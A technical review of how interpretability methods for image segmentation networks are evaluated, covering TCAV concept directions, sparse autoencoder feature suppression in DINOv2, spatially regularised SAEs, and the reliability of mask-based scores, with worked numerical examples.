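Treating each pixel as a sample provides many samples but lets large objects dominate the score. If nine obstacles cover 100 pixels each and a tenth covers 9,100, the tenth supplies 91 per cent of the samples. Averaging within each obstacle first would avoid this. The score also uses only the direction of each change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

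The network labelled each pixel as obstacle, road or background. A user noticed that it sometimes missed obstacles in the shadow of trees, and marked image patches with and without shadows. A small network trained on these patches found more examples. The segmentation network performed worse on photographs with shadows, and according to the TCAV scores, "shadow" influenced all three classes.

The dataset has no shadow labels, but it has detailed labels for types of obstacle that the main network wasn't trained on. Zhao and colleagues used these labels to check the same procedure for "dog". Only about half of the 50 patches it ranked highest contained dogs. When they instead used activations from VGG-16, an image classifier, about 90 per cent did. A concept direction can therefore be unreliable if the network's activations don't separate the concept well. Without shadow labels, nobody could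 measure how well the "shadow" examples matched.

To test whether shadows caused the errors, the researchers added artificial shadows to the training images and trained the network further.

| Network | Road IoU | Obstacle IoU | Background IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN, before | 75.8 | 50.6 | 95.4 |
| DenseNet-FCN, with shadows | 83.6 | 53.1 | 96.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, before | 82.8 | 57.4 | 96.8 |
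| DeepLabV3+, with shadows | 82.8 | 58.6 | 96.8 |

The improvement suggests that shadows were worth investigating. But it doesn't show that the network used the direction v, because varied training images often help for other reasons. Training for equally long without the added shadows would be a fairer comparison. A test of the concept itself would be to remove the "shadow" direction from the activations and check whether the network then detects the obstacles it had missed.

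### Which tests measure faithfulness

One way to judge these tests is by how well a copy of the object's mask would do. The copy would fail Hoyer and colleagues' test because it highlights nothing outside the digit. The planted texture comes closest to a real test of faithfulness, since the drop in IoU shows what the network relies on independently of any heatmap, but it covers only biases that researchers plant.

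Deletion and insertion also measure faithfulness, but only to the network's behaviour on altered images, and a copy of the mask can score well on both. Sakib and colleagues' leakage measure would tend to favour such a copy, because it gives no special weight to any pixel outside the object. The PiPS ratings don't measure faithfulness. A TCAV score describes how the network responds to a small change in its activations, but it is evidence about shadows only if the direction of that change represents shadows.

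## Removing sparse features and measuring what the segmentation loses

Stevens and colleagues removed sparse features from DINOv2 to see which pixel labels changed, and the "sand" result in the first section comes from this test. The researchers who fitted a "shadow" direction in a road-scene network did not test it this way. How much the DINOv2 test proves depends mostly on how Stevens and colleagues removed a feature and how they chose it.

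The labels come from the researchers' linear probe, which classifies the final patch tokens into 151 ADE20K classes. The SAE works one layer earlier, on layer 11 of 12, and learned its features from ImageNet photographs. Samuel Stevens' *Module contrib.semseg*, an outline in the code's documentation, lists the steps in order: train the probe, measure it, find features for each class, suppress them, and measure the probe again class by class.

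### The suppression formula

The SAE reconstructs an activation vector x only approximately, as x̂. The researchers therefore keep the error e = x − x̂, change one entry of the sparse vector from f_i to f_i′, decode the result and add e back. Everything except the changed entry cancels:

x′ = x + (f_i′ − f_i) · d_i

Here d_i is the feature's dictionary direction. Without the added error, x′ would also lack whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and that alone might change the probe's labels.

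Setting f_i′ to zero subtracts f_i · d_i. At a patch where the feature is inactive, f_i is already zero, so the edit can affect that patch only through the last layer of DINOv2, where patches exchange information. If the sand feature is active only on sand, most of the image reaches the last layer unchanged, which makes it less impressive that the labels outside the sand hardly changed.

The researchers' numerical test uses a much stronger edit. According to OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg*, a later version of the documentation, it sets the feature to −2 times its highest observed value m_i at every patch:

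x′ = x − (f_i + 2m_i) · d_i

Suppose m_i is 10 and the feature has the value 8 on a patch of sand and 0 on a patch of sky. Setting it to zero subtracts 8 units of d_i from the sand and nothing from the sky. The stronger edit sets it to −20 on both patches, which subtracts 28 units from the sand and 20 from the sky. This is a harder test of side effects because it changes every patch. But it no longer shows what happens when the feature is simply absent, and the negative values raise the same concern about unnatural activations as Baker's edits to the image generator.

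### Choosing the feature

In the published examples, a user highlights patches, such as all those filled with sand. The software adds up each feature's activations over these patches and lists the features with the highest totals as candidates. The user then looks at the ImageNet pictures that most activate each candidate and decides which feature represents sand.

The totals alone don't favour features that are specific to a class. A feature with the value 5 on every patch of every image would rank above one with the value 4 on sand and 0 elsewhere. The user has to notice from the pictures that the first feature isn't specific to sand. The researchers also chose the SAE's learning rate and sparsity setting by inspecting its features, so their judgement influenced the features before the search for any class began.

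The numerical test can choose features automatically. OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg.quantitative* describes a function that looks up one feature for each of the 151 classes. The function uses only patches where a minimum share of pixels have the same label, which excludes patches that straddle the edge between, say, a bed and the floor.

### What a selective effect looks like

Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "bed" feature in one bedroom photograph. The probe then labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table", so the information that separates the two survived the edit. General damage to the activations would more likely have produced scattered labels, or the same wrong label across the whole bed. "Table" is wrong, but a table, like a bed, is a piece of furniture with a broad flat top.

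For example, suppose the probe gives a bedspread patch a score of 9 for "bed", 6 for "table" and 2 for "sky". If the edit lowers only the bed score, by 4, the scores become 5, 6 and 2, and the label changes to "table". The new label is the class that originally scored second, and a sensible second choice suggests that the edit left the other scores mostly intact.

The researchers report similar results for a painting and a toilet, which disappeared from the segmentation while the rest of the image kept its labels. Suppressing a "car" feature removed all the cars in a street scene but also a van. ADE20K has separate classes for cars and vans, so by its labels, losing the van is a side effect. A person might instead conclude that the feature represents vehicles of roughly that shape. Similarly, when Losch and colleagues removed the car channels from their bottleneck, the network lost most of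 the trucks. In both cases the side effect helps show what the feature or channels respond to.

The February 2025 version of the paper gives these results as examples, without per-class numbers. The examples show that suppression can be selective in images the researchers picked, but not how many of the 151 classes it works for or how often it fails for beds.

### Counting what changes elsewhere

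Dense labels suit this kind of test because the rest of each image serves as a comparison. When the researchers suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP, a classifier changed its answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. That answer is one label for the whole photograph, so it can't show whether the edit also damaged information about the branch or the sky. In a segmentation, if the edit targets a bed that covers 60 of the 256 patches, the other 196 show what else it changed.

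The numerical test that OSU NLP Group describes turns this into two rates for a class c:

target change rate = patches that lose the label c / patches first labelled c

other change rate = other patches that change label / all other patches

A selective feature has a high target rate and a low other rate. The test compares four kinds of edit, which use a random vector, a random sparse feature, an automatically chosen feature and a feature chosen by hand. The first two show how many labels change when the edit is not chosen to affect the class.

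Even a low other rate can mean many side effects, because most classes cover little of an image. Suppose beds cover 5 per cent of all patches, the target rate is 80 per cent and the other rate is 5 per cent. The changed patches inside beds then make up 4 per cent of all patches and those outside beds make up 4.75 per cent, so more than half of the changed patches are side effects.

The counts also leave out changes too small to alter a label. If a floor patch scores 9 for "floor" and 3 for "rug", an edit that lowers the "floor" score by 4 leaves the label unchanged but cuts its lead from 6 points to 2. Recording the scores as well as the labels would show such changes.

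Both rates are calculated from the probe's own labels. The human labels are used to train the probe and help choose the feature, but not to count changes. With an mIoU of 35.1 per cent, the probe makes many mistakes, and some edits will correct them. If an edit changes a pillow's label from "bed" to "pillow", the patch counts as changed, just as it would if the edit had made a correct label wrong. Comparing the labels before and after the edit with the human masks would separate corrections from new errors without new annotation.

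The documentation describes the summary as a mean over classes, but the code OSU NLP Group published with it pools the patches of all classes before calculating the rate. Suppose an edit changes 90 per cent of 9,000 wall patches and another changes 10 per cent of 1,000 bed patches. The mean over the two classes is 50 per cent, while the pooled rate is 82 per cent. Walls, sky and floors, which cover many patches, could therefore produce a good pooled rate even if suppression failed for most objects. The code also stores the counts for each class and the labels that the changed patches received, which are needed to check whether the "bed" example is typical.

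### The experimenter's probe

Even good results for every class would not show how DINOv2 itself uses these features. The label "bed" comes from the probe, so the experiment shows what a linear classifier can extract from the activations. The edit still affects the probe's output after passing through the last layer of DINOv2, which the researchers did not train, but this shows only that some information about the feature reaches the final tokens in a form the probe can use.

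The choice of feature also makes a high target rate likely from the start. If w_bed is the vector of the probe's weights for "bed", and the last layer is ignored for simplicity, the edit changes the bed score by

(f_i′ − f_i) · (w_bed · d_i)

Training the probe adjusts w_bed so that bed patches get high bed scores. A feature that is active mainly on beds adds d_i to those patches, so training will tend to make w_bed · d_i positive. Suppressing the feature would then lower the bed score even if DINOv2 did not use the feature.

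The random vectors and features aren't a sufficient comparison, since they have no link to beds. A more demanding comparison would use a direction linked to beds that doesn't come from an SAE, such as the average activation on bed patches minus the average on all other patches. If subtracting this direction removed as many beds with no more side effects, the SAE would have added nothing to the test.

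Training a new probe after the suppression would test whether the edited activations still contain the information needed to find an object, rather than whether the original probe can still find it. Suppose two features are active on beds and the original probe relies on only one. Suppressing that feature could remove every bed from the original probe's segmentation, while a new probe trained on the edited activations could still find the beds using the other feature.

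Language-model research has a similar test and some evidence of its weakness. Karvonen (2024), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a score called targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which removes the features linked to one class and compares the drop in accuracy of that class's probe with the drops for other classes' probes. The score distinguished between SAE designs. *SAEBench*, Neuronpedia's collection of tests for SAEs, also applied it to SAEs trained on networks with random weights. SAEs for trained networks did significantly better on most of the tests, but TPP was the exception. *SAEBench* cautions against reading much into this, because TPP measures relative changes and probes on a random network start from a much lower accuracy. Still, an SAE can evidently get a good score of this kind even if the network it was trained on has learned nothing.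 Running the ADE20K test on a DINOv2 with random weights would show whether the same is true there.

### Ablations in an SAE trained from another seed

A "bed" feature could also depend on the particular SAE. Training starts from random weights set by a number, the seed, and SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds learn partly different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a feature from one SAE has the same effect as removing its counterpart in another.

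Li first pairs the features of two SAEs one to one so that the paired directions agree as closely as possible overall. The next step removes a feature at one layer, runs the remaining layers and records the change δ in all the tokens that the network outputs. Removing the counterpart gives a second change, δ′. Summed over the test images, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. For example, a pair just passes if the second change has the same direction as the first but half its size. The test uses no probe, so the result doesn't depend on a classifier the experimenter trained.

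Li trained five SAEs for each setting and took 128 features from each. Every feature has a counterpart in each of the four other SAEs, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Features active per token | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 11.9% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | – | 40.5% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 69.9% |
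| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41.3% |

Li used the second setting to develop the test, so its share is less independent than the others. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had random dictionary directions, or when Li kept the trained SAEs and shuffled the pairs. The shares are therefore far above chance, but at layer 6 nearly nine out of ten ablations don't carry over.

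It is unclear how much of the gap between the layers comes from depth. An edit at layer 6 passes through more layers, which could magnify small differences. The SAEs for layer 6 are also much less sparse, with about 9 per cent of their features active on each token. At layer 11, halving the number of features raised the share from 40.5 to 69.9 per cent, so the SAE's design matters as well.

Many earlier comparisons of SAEs looked only at whether the directions agree. Li's results show why this isn't enough. If c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strength, the same error measured at the edited layer is

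1 + r² − 2rcρ

With r = 1, c = 0.98 and ρ = 0.95, the value is 0.14. If the second feature is active on somewhat different patches and ρ falls to 0.8, the value rises to 0.43, even though the directions agree as well as before. A rule that predicts a pass when this value is at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in the three main settings. One persistent exception had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, so later layers can turn similar edits into different results.

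The closest setting for Stevens and colleagues is layer 11 of DINOv2. Their SAE has four times as many features as Li's larger ones and was trained on 100 million activation vectors, compared with roughly one million for Li's, so we can't assume the 40.5 per cent applies to it. The "bed" result would stand even if a pair failed, since the edit did change the labels in that photograph, but a failed pair would undermine the further claim that DINOv2 has its own "bed" feature, which any SAE would find.

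Li's test also doesn't measure effects on concepts. Two edits could differ by more than the limit even if both turn beds into tables. Li wanted to know whether features that pass keep the same name in the other SAE, but too few features could be named from object annotations to answer this. The suppression test could help if one suppressed the counterpart of the "bed" feature in a second SAE and compared the two rates for "bed".

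### Drawing the edited activations as an image

The new label after a feature is suppressed also doesn't fully establish what the feature represents. When "bed" becomes "table", the edit may have removed a bed, or only the look of soft cloth. Dense labels can't distinguish the two if the bed and the cloth cover the same pixels, and neither can pictures of the most active regions. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning the edited activations back into an image.

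They multiply a feature's value by a factor γ, which changes the activation vector to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · f_i · d_i

This is the suppression formula again, and γ = 0 removes the feature. They edit only the smallest set of patches that makes up at least 80 per cent of the feature's total activation. The last layer of the network then processes the result, and a separately trained decoder generates an image from the patch tokens. Comparing the images for low and high γ can show, for example, that one feature controls whether a bird has a pattern and another controls how dense the pattern is, although both are active on the same feathers.

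To test whether these images help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about a feature and two new photographs that the vision network represents similarly. The language model had to pick the photograph that activates the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows its accuracy for 1,000 features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on each of four datasets. NABirds and CUB contain photographs of bird species, and Cars contains photographs of car models.

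| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Most active images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Most active images and edited images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Most and least active images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The edited images raise accuracy by one or two points for birds and cars but lower it on ImageNet. Photographs in which the feature is inactive help considerably more, and they need no decoder. The reconstructions seem to contain some extra information where categories differ in fine details, which is also where dense labels are least likely to have a suitable class.

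The same objection applies to the decoder as to the probe. It was trained to draw plausible images from patch tokens, and an edited token may be unlike any in its training data. If the decoder has learned that dense spots usually come with dark feathers, it may darken the feathers when an edit adds spots, even if the feature has nothing to do with colour. Gu and colleagues' test checks whether the images help predict when a feature is active, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal this kind of error. Segmenting the reconstructions before and after an edit into parts such as wing, beak and background would at least show whether the decoder had changed parts that the edit left alone.

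## Matching sparse features to labelled regions

Suppressing a "bed" feature is most informative if the SAE has one feature for beds. Often it has several, each active on only some of a bed's patches. Mencattini and colleagues call this fragmentation. It leaves holes in the features' activation maps inside the object, and neighbouring patches of the same region activate different features.

Reconstruction error can't show that an SAE has split one object among several features. Suppose a bed covers 40 patches, and three features are active on 16, 14 and 10 of them, with no overlap. If each feature's direction fits its own patches, the SAE reconstructs the whole bed well. But against the bed mask, the best of the three features has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57. A single feature active on all 40 patches would have an F1 of 1, perhaps with the same reconstruction error.

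### Why an ordinary SAE ignores the arrangement of patches

The training loss of an ordinary SAE on one image is the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each patch, both computed from that patch alone. Shuffling the 256 patches of a photograph, while keeping each activation vector with its sparse vector, would therefore leave the loss unchanged. This means the loss does not favor a feature that fills a compact area over one that is active on the same number of scattered patches. The same is true of TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries at each patch.

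The maps of an ordinary SAE still have some spatial structure, because neighbouring patches have similar activations and so tend to activate the same features. But when two features fit a patch almost equally well, nothing in the loss favours the one that is active in neighbouring patches.

SPATIAL-SAE, the method that Mencattini and colleagues propose, adds such a preference. It divides the dictionary into smooth features, for content that neighbouring patches share, and local features, for edges and small objects. If s_p and r_p are the values of the smooth and local features at patch p, the added penalty is, apart from constant factors,

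μ·[Σ‖s_p − s_q‖² + κ·Σ‖r_p‖² − Σ‖r_p − r_q‖²]

The first and last sums run over pairs of neighbouring patches, and the middle one runs over all patches. The constant κ is just large enough to keep the penalty from becoming negative.

The first sum penalises holes in smooth features. If a smooth feature has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 along a row of six patches, the differences between adjacent patches add nothing to the sum, whereas the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 add 4. The last sum has a minus sign, so the penalty is lower when a local feature differs from its neighbours, as a feature for a thin pole in front of a wall would.

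In addition to the penalty, the encoder estimates the smooth features at a patch from up to 12 surrounding patches, without using the patch's own activation. It then uses the local features to explain what remains. A smooth "wall" feature could be active on a patch that shows a small picture, because the patches around it show wall. This fills holes in the feature's map, but the map then partly describes a patch's surroundings.

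### Two scores from the masks

Mencattini and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2 with the ADE20K labels. Their first score, normalised F1, compares the feature that best matches each class with a linear probe trained for the same class. They count a feature as active wherever its value is above zero. For each class, they divide the best feature's F1 by the probe's F1, then average the results over classes. If the best feature for "sofa" has an F1 of 0.52 and the probe reaches 0.80, the score for that class is 65 per cent. Dividing by the probe's F1 allows for differences in how well DINOv2 represents each class.

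The average includes only classes for which the probe's F1 is above 0.6, which may leave out many small or thin objects. Each class is also scored only on images that contain it, as in Net2Vec, so activity in other images doesn't lower a feature's score.

The second score, region coherence, uses all the features at once. For two patches of the same image, the researchers compute the cosine similarity of their sparse vectors, after subtracting the image's average. They then compare pairs within one labelled region with pairs from different regions:

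coherence = 100 × average over distances of (similarity within regions − similarity across regions)

If patches three steps apart have an average similarity of 0.30 within regions and 0.10 across them, that distance contributes 20. Comparing pairs at equal distances matters because patches from the same region tend to be closer together.

### Better matches and worse reconstruction

The first section's result, a normalised F1 of 65.4 per cent for SPATIAL-SAE against 57.5 for a standard SAE, comes from TopK with 16 active features per patch. In the same test, region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9. With three other ways of enforcing sparsity, normalised F1 rose by 4.4 to 5.0 points. But with TopK, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs (R²) fell from 70.4 to 52.4 per cent.

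The researchers also varied the number of active features. The table shows some of the TopK results as percentages, averaged over five training runs.

| Active features per patch | Standard SAE, R² | Standard SAE, normalised F1 | SPATIAL-SAE, R² | SPATIAL-SAE, normalised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
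| 256 | 91.2 | 48.0 | 69.1 | 57.3 |

SPATIAL-SAE always matches the masks better than the standard SAE with the same number of active features, but the advantage is small or absent when their reconstruction quality is equal. SPATIAL-SAE needs 256 active features to reconstruct about as well as the standard SAE does with 16, and their F1 scores are then nearly the same. However, the standard SAE can't reach an F1 of 65 per cent simply by reconstructing less accurately. Reducing its active features from 16 to 8 lowered its R² by 9.3 points and raised its F1 by only half a point.

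Mencattini and colleagues found that reconstruction loses the most accuracy on patterns that change quickly from patch to patch. The standard SAE's advantage in R² is 0.11 for the slowest patterns and 0.37 for the fastest. They say that concepts don't occur at these high spatial frequencies. That is plausible for walls and ceilings, but less so for a street lamp, which may be only one patch wide.

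The practical effect of an R² of 52 per cent is unclear. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) rounded DINOv3 activations more and more coarsely and found that a segmentation probe lost almost no performance until R² fell to about 80 per cent. SPATIAL-SAE and the standard SAE with 16 active features are both far below that level, but an SAE's errors may affect different information than rounding does. Running a segmentation probe on the reconstructed activations would show which classes are segmented less accurately.

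The researchers then trained the same models on COCO-Stuff without adjusting any settings. Normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points, depending on how they enforced sparsity, and region coherence rose by 6.5 to 9.0 points. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from tuning the method to ADE20K.

### Whether the masks favour smooth features

Labelled regions are mostly connected areas, and SPATIAL-SAE rewards features that are active over connected areas, so it could score better without finding better concepts. Suppose a standard SAE feature is active on 24 of a bed's 40 patches and nowhere else, for an F1 of 0.75. If smoothing its map after training fills in 12 of the 16 missing patches, F1 rises to 0.95 without any change to the feature's direction. A standard SAE with smoothed maps would therefore be a useful baseline for SPATIAL-SAE.

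Region coherence is especially easy to raise by smoothing. When Mencattini and colleagues increased the penalty strength μ from 0.01 to 0.1, coherence typically rose by 16 points while normalised F1 fell by 43. Coherence also excludes patches on region boundaries, where smoothing should do the most damage. The increase in coherence from 15.5 to 25.9 is therefore weak evidence on its own. Normalised F1 is more reliable because too much smoothing lowers it.

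To test whether smoothing explains the gain in F1, the researchers trained a version with smooth features but no local ones. At the strength used in the main tests (0.001), the version with both kinds had a higher normalised F1 in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 6.1 points, so the local features do help. But at a strength of 0.01, the average difference was only 0.2 points. The best smooth-only model reached 66.0 per cent, against 71.0 for the best model with both kinds and 57.5 for the standard SAE. Smoothing alone can thus produce more than half of the largest gain, though both models reconstruct poorly, with an R² of 41.9 and 35.1 per cent.

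Synthetic data allow a test that doesn't depend on human masks. The researchers generated activations on a 16 by 16 grid from 256 known directions. Some directions were active over areas made by blurring random noise, and others in small chequered spots. They used a different process from the probability model behind their penalty, because a method will do well on data that follow its own assumptions. SPATIAL-SAE was better than a standard SAE at identifying where the known directions were active in all 300 comparisons with TopK, and in 85 per cent of those with the ordinary ReLU version.

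The synthetic data still favour the method, because its two penalties encourage the smooth areas and alternating spots that the data contain. One parameter used to generate the data controls how strongly neighbouring positions resemble each other. At 0, neighbours have no tendency to be alike, but the researchers tested only values from 4 to 64.

The comparison was also uneven because SPATIAL-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the synthetic activations separately, while the standard SAE received only their sum. A fairer baseline would receive both parts but have no spatial penalty. Adding the penalty to this baseline improved F1 in 91 per cent of 159 settings with the weakest penalty and in 79 per cent with the strongest. This is evidence that the penalty helps, but it doesn't show that the encoder can separate the two parts itself, as it must on real images.

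Finally, the researchers had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, give the best feature for each class two ratings from 1 to 10. The model received the seven images that activated the feature most, with the active regions marked, but not the class or the method. The consistency rating measured whether the regions showed the same thing in every image. The coverage rating measured how completely and tightly the map covered what the model judged the feature to represent. SPATIAL-SAE scored higher on both ratings, for every way of enforcing sparsity and on both datasets. On COCO-Stuff, the gains were 0.14 to 0.73 points for consistency and 0.34 to 0.74 for coverage.

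Like the masks, the coverage rating favors filled regions. The other rating is more independent, and its improvement suggests that SPATIAL-SAE does more than fill holes. But the masks still determined which features the language model received, and the ratings come from one training run per model.

### INSIGHT and the difference between a fragment and a part

A feature that covers only part of an object may correspond to a meaningful part or to an arbitrary fragment. A wheel feature leaves most of a car uncovered, so against a car mask it scores no better than a feature active on a random piece of the car, but part labels can distinguish the two.

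Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHT*, used both part labels (PartImageNet) and labels for whole regions (COCO-Stuff). Their model, which they later renamed CFM, is an 8,192-feature SAE for CLIP. During training, the first 66 or so features must reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger set must do so, and so on in six steps. This encourages the early features to represent broad concepts and the later ones to add details. Before the SAE processes a patch's activation, a step called guided pooling averages it with those of similar patches in the image.

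They used three scores. For locality, they take each label in each image, find the feature whose active region has the highest IoU with it, and average these IoUs. For consistency, they choose one feature per label and average its IoU over all images in which both the feature and the label occur. Impurity measures how a feature's activity in an image is divided between labels. If p_l is the share that falls on label l,

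impurity = −Σ_l p_l · log p_l

A feature with all its activity on one label has an impurity of 0. With natural logarithms, a split of 90 to 10 between two labels gives 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69.

The table shows the researchers' results on COCO-Stuff. Wizwand's *Concept Interpretability on COCO-stuff (test)* also lists these results. PatchSAE is an earlier SAE for patches, and SALF-CBM uses a fixed list of concepts. MSAE and DN-CBM describe whole images, so their maps come from LRP, an attribution method.

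| Method | Locality (higher is better) | Consistency (higher is better) | Impurity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT | 44.5 | 13.1 | 0.539 |
| PatchSAE | 34.6 | 12.7 | 0.663 |
| MSAE | 20.0 | 7.9 | 1.198 |
| SALF-CBM | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.143 |
| DN-CBM | 17.9 | 5.7 | 1.235 |

INSIGHT also came first on PartImageNet, with a locality of 44.3, a consistency of 15.3 and an impurity of 0.33.

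The gap between locality and consistency is more informative than the ranking. In a typical image, some INSIGHT feature overlaps a labelled region with an IoU of about 0.45, but no single feature does nearly as well across images, and the average consistency is only 0.13. Different features seem to cover the same kind of region in different photographs, which is also a form of fragmentation. By this measure, INSIGHT is hardly better than PatchSAE.

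Locality can be high partly because the best feature is chosen separately for each image from thousands of maps. When Wittenmayer and colleagues replaced their SAE with one that uses an ordinary sparsity penalty, locality on COCO-Stuff rose from 44.3 to 47.4, while consistency fell from 13.2 to 2.3. Testing an untrained SAE would show how much locality comes from this selection alone.

Consistency and impurity can also overrate a feature. Consistency is measured only on images in which the chosen feature is active, so a feature that misses most dogs can still score well. Impurity treats the background as another label, so a feature that is active only on the background of a PartImageNet photograph gets a perfect score.

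Smoothing with guided pooling can improve one mask score and worsen another. Without it, consistency on COCO-Stuff fell from 13.2 to 8.1, but impurity improved from 0.54 to 0.45. Locality barely changed (44.3 to 44.6). Pooling probably helps a feature cover similar regions in different images, but also spreads some of its activity over the edges of those regions.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also segmented images by comparing the SAE's reconstructions with CLIP's vectors for class names. The average mIoU over eight benchmarks was 41.3, against 41.4 without the SAE, although the SAE explained only about 73 per cent of the variance by the end of training. A fairly large reconstruction error can therefore have almost no effect on segmentation accuracy. This makes SPATIAL-SAE's R² of 52 per cent less worrying, though it is still well below 73 per cent.

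People rated more than half of the INSIGHT features they saw as mostly or completely consistent. But they judged only the five images that activated each feature most, and they did not rate features from other methods. The survey included random sets of images as a check, and the researchers excluded anyone who rated such a set above 3 out of 5. This removes careless participants, but it also makes the remaining ratings of random sets too low to serve as a fair baseline.

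To find features that represent parts or special cases of others, the researchers checked which features are active on the same patches. If at least 75 per cent of a feature's activity, weighted by strength, falls on patches where a second feature is also active, they treat the second as its parent. For example, "alloy wheels" has "motor car" as a parent. They then used a language model, GPT-5.5, to classify 1,000 such pairs from images. It classified both features as consistent in 727 pairs, but identified a clear parent-child relation in only 376 of those, and its choice of parent matched theirs in 300.

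Many of the other pairs may be fragments of one concept rather than a whole and its part. Part masks could help distinguish the two cases. A real wheel feature should match wheel masks across many cars, while a fragment of a car feature would cover different parts in different photographs.

### Blocks of directions

An object can also split across features because its patches look different. In an example from Fel and colleagues, one feature of an ordinary SAE is active on a rabbit's ears and another on its face. They argue that many concepts vary in several ways at once, so a single direction captures only part of each. A penalty on differences between neighbours doesn't address this cause.

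Their block-sparse dictionaries group directions into blocks of b. At each patch, two of their three versions keep the k blocks with the largest overall strength and set the others to zero. A block's strength shows how strongly a concept is present, and its b values show which variety of the concept it is. In one example, one block is active across a rabbit's whole face, with different values for the nose and the eyes. When they allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block on DINOv3 used only about three.

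They tested whether blocks match labels by finding the best block for each ImageNet class. Blocks reached a higher F1 than single SAE features at every k tested, and the gap grew with b. But ImageNet labels each photograph with only one class, so this result shows that blocks detect classes, not that they cover the object's pixels. The maps were also smoother. One measure of smoothness was Dirichlet energy, which adds up squared differences between neighbours, much as SPATIAL-SAE's first penalty does. A map that is equally active everywhere would be perfectly smooth.

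Blocks also have a built-in advantage at equal k, because each active block contributes b numbers instead of one. If three features each cover a different part of a rabbit, grouping them covers more of the rabbit than any one does, even if the directions stay the same. A researcher could use dense labels to test whether blocks do more than this by comparing, for each ADE20K class, the best block of three directions with the best group of three features from an ordinary SAE, counting a patch as active if any of the three is active.

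## Testing the scores with untrained features and faulty labels

Region coherence rises with smoothing, and locality rises with the number of feature maps to choose from. High values on either can therefore have little to do with concepts, and the same may be true of IoU and F1. Researchers can check a score by applying it to cases where they know what should happen, such as untrained features or deliberately faulty labels.

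### Labels with deliberate mistakes

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores that measure how well a label describes a unit. Each score compares how active the unit is on each input with whether that input carries the label. The inputs can be images, words or pixels.

Both their tests start from the correct label for a unit. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the positive labels, which imitates an overly narrow description, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many inputs have it, which imitates an overly broad description. A usable score should fall in both tests.

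Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 street-lamp pixels among 100,000 pixels.

| Score | Correct labels | Half the lamp labels missing | Twice as many lamp labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy, the share of pixels on which the unit's activity and the label agree, barely changes because nearly all pixels have neither activity nor a label. The change is smaller for rarer concepts, whereas the IoU of a perfect unit halves no matter how rare the concept is.

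Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on simulated units and on real ones from vision and language models. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units in every test. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real units. (The paper uses "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
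|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Precision alone | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Recall alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was the only other score that passed. The AUROC failed one of the two tests, both when the activity was used to predict the label and when the label was used to predict the activity. This failure matters less for photographs with one large object. If the object fills 40 per cent of the pixels, even accuracy falls by 0.2 when half the labels are missing.

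Many human checks fail in the same way as precision. Raters who see only the images that activate a unit most, as they did when checking Network Dissection's labels, can judge only precision. If a unit responds to dogs and cats but not to bears or monkeys, they would accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

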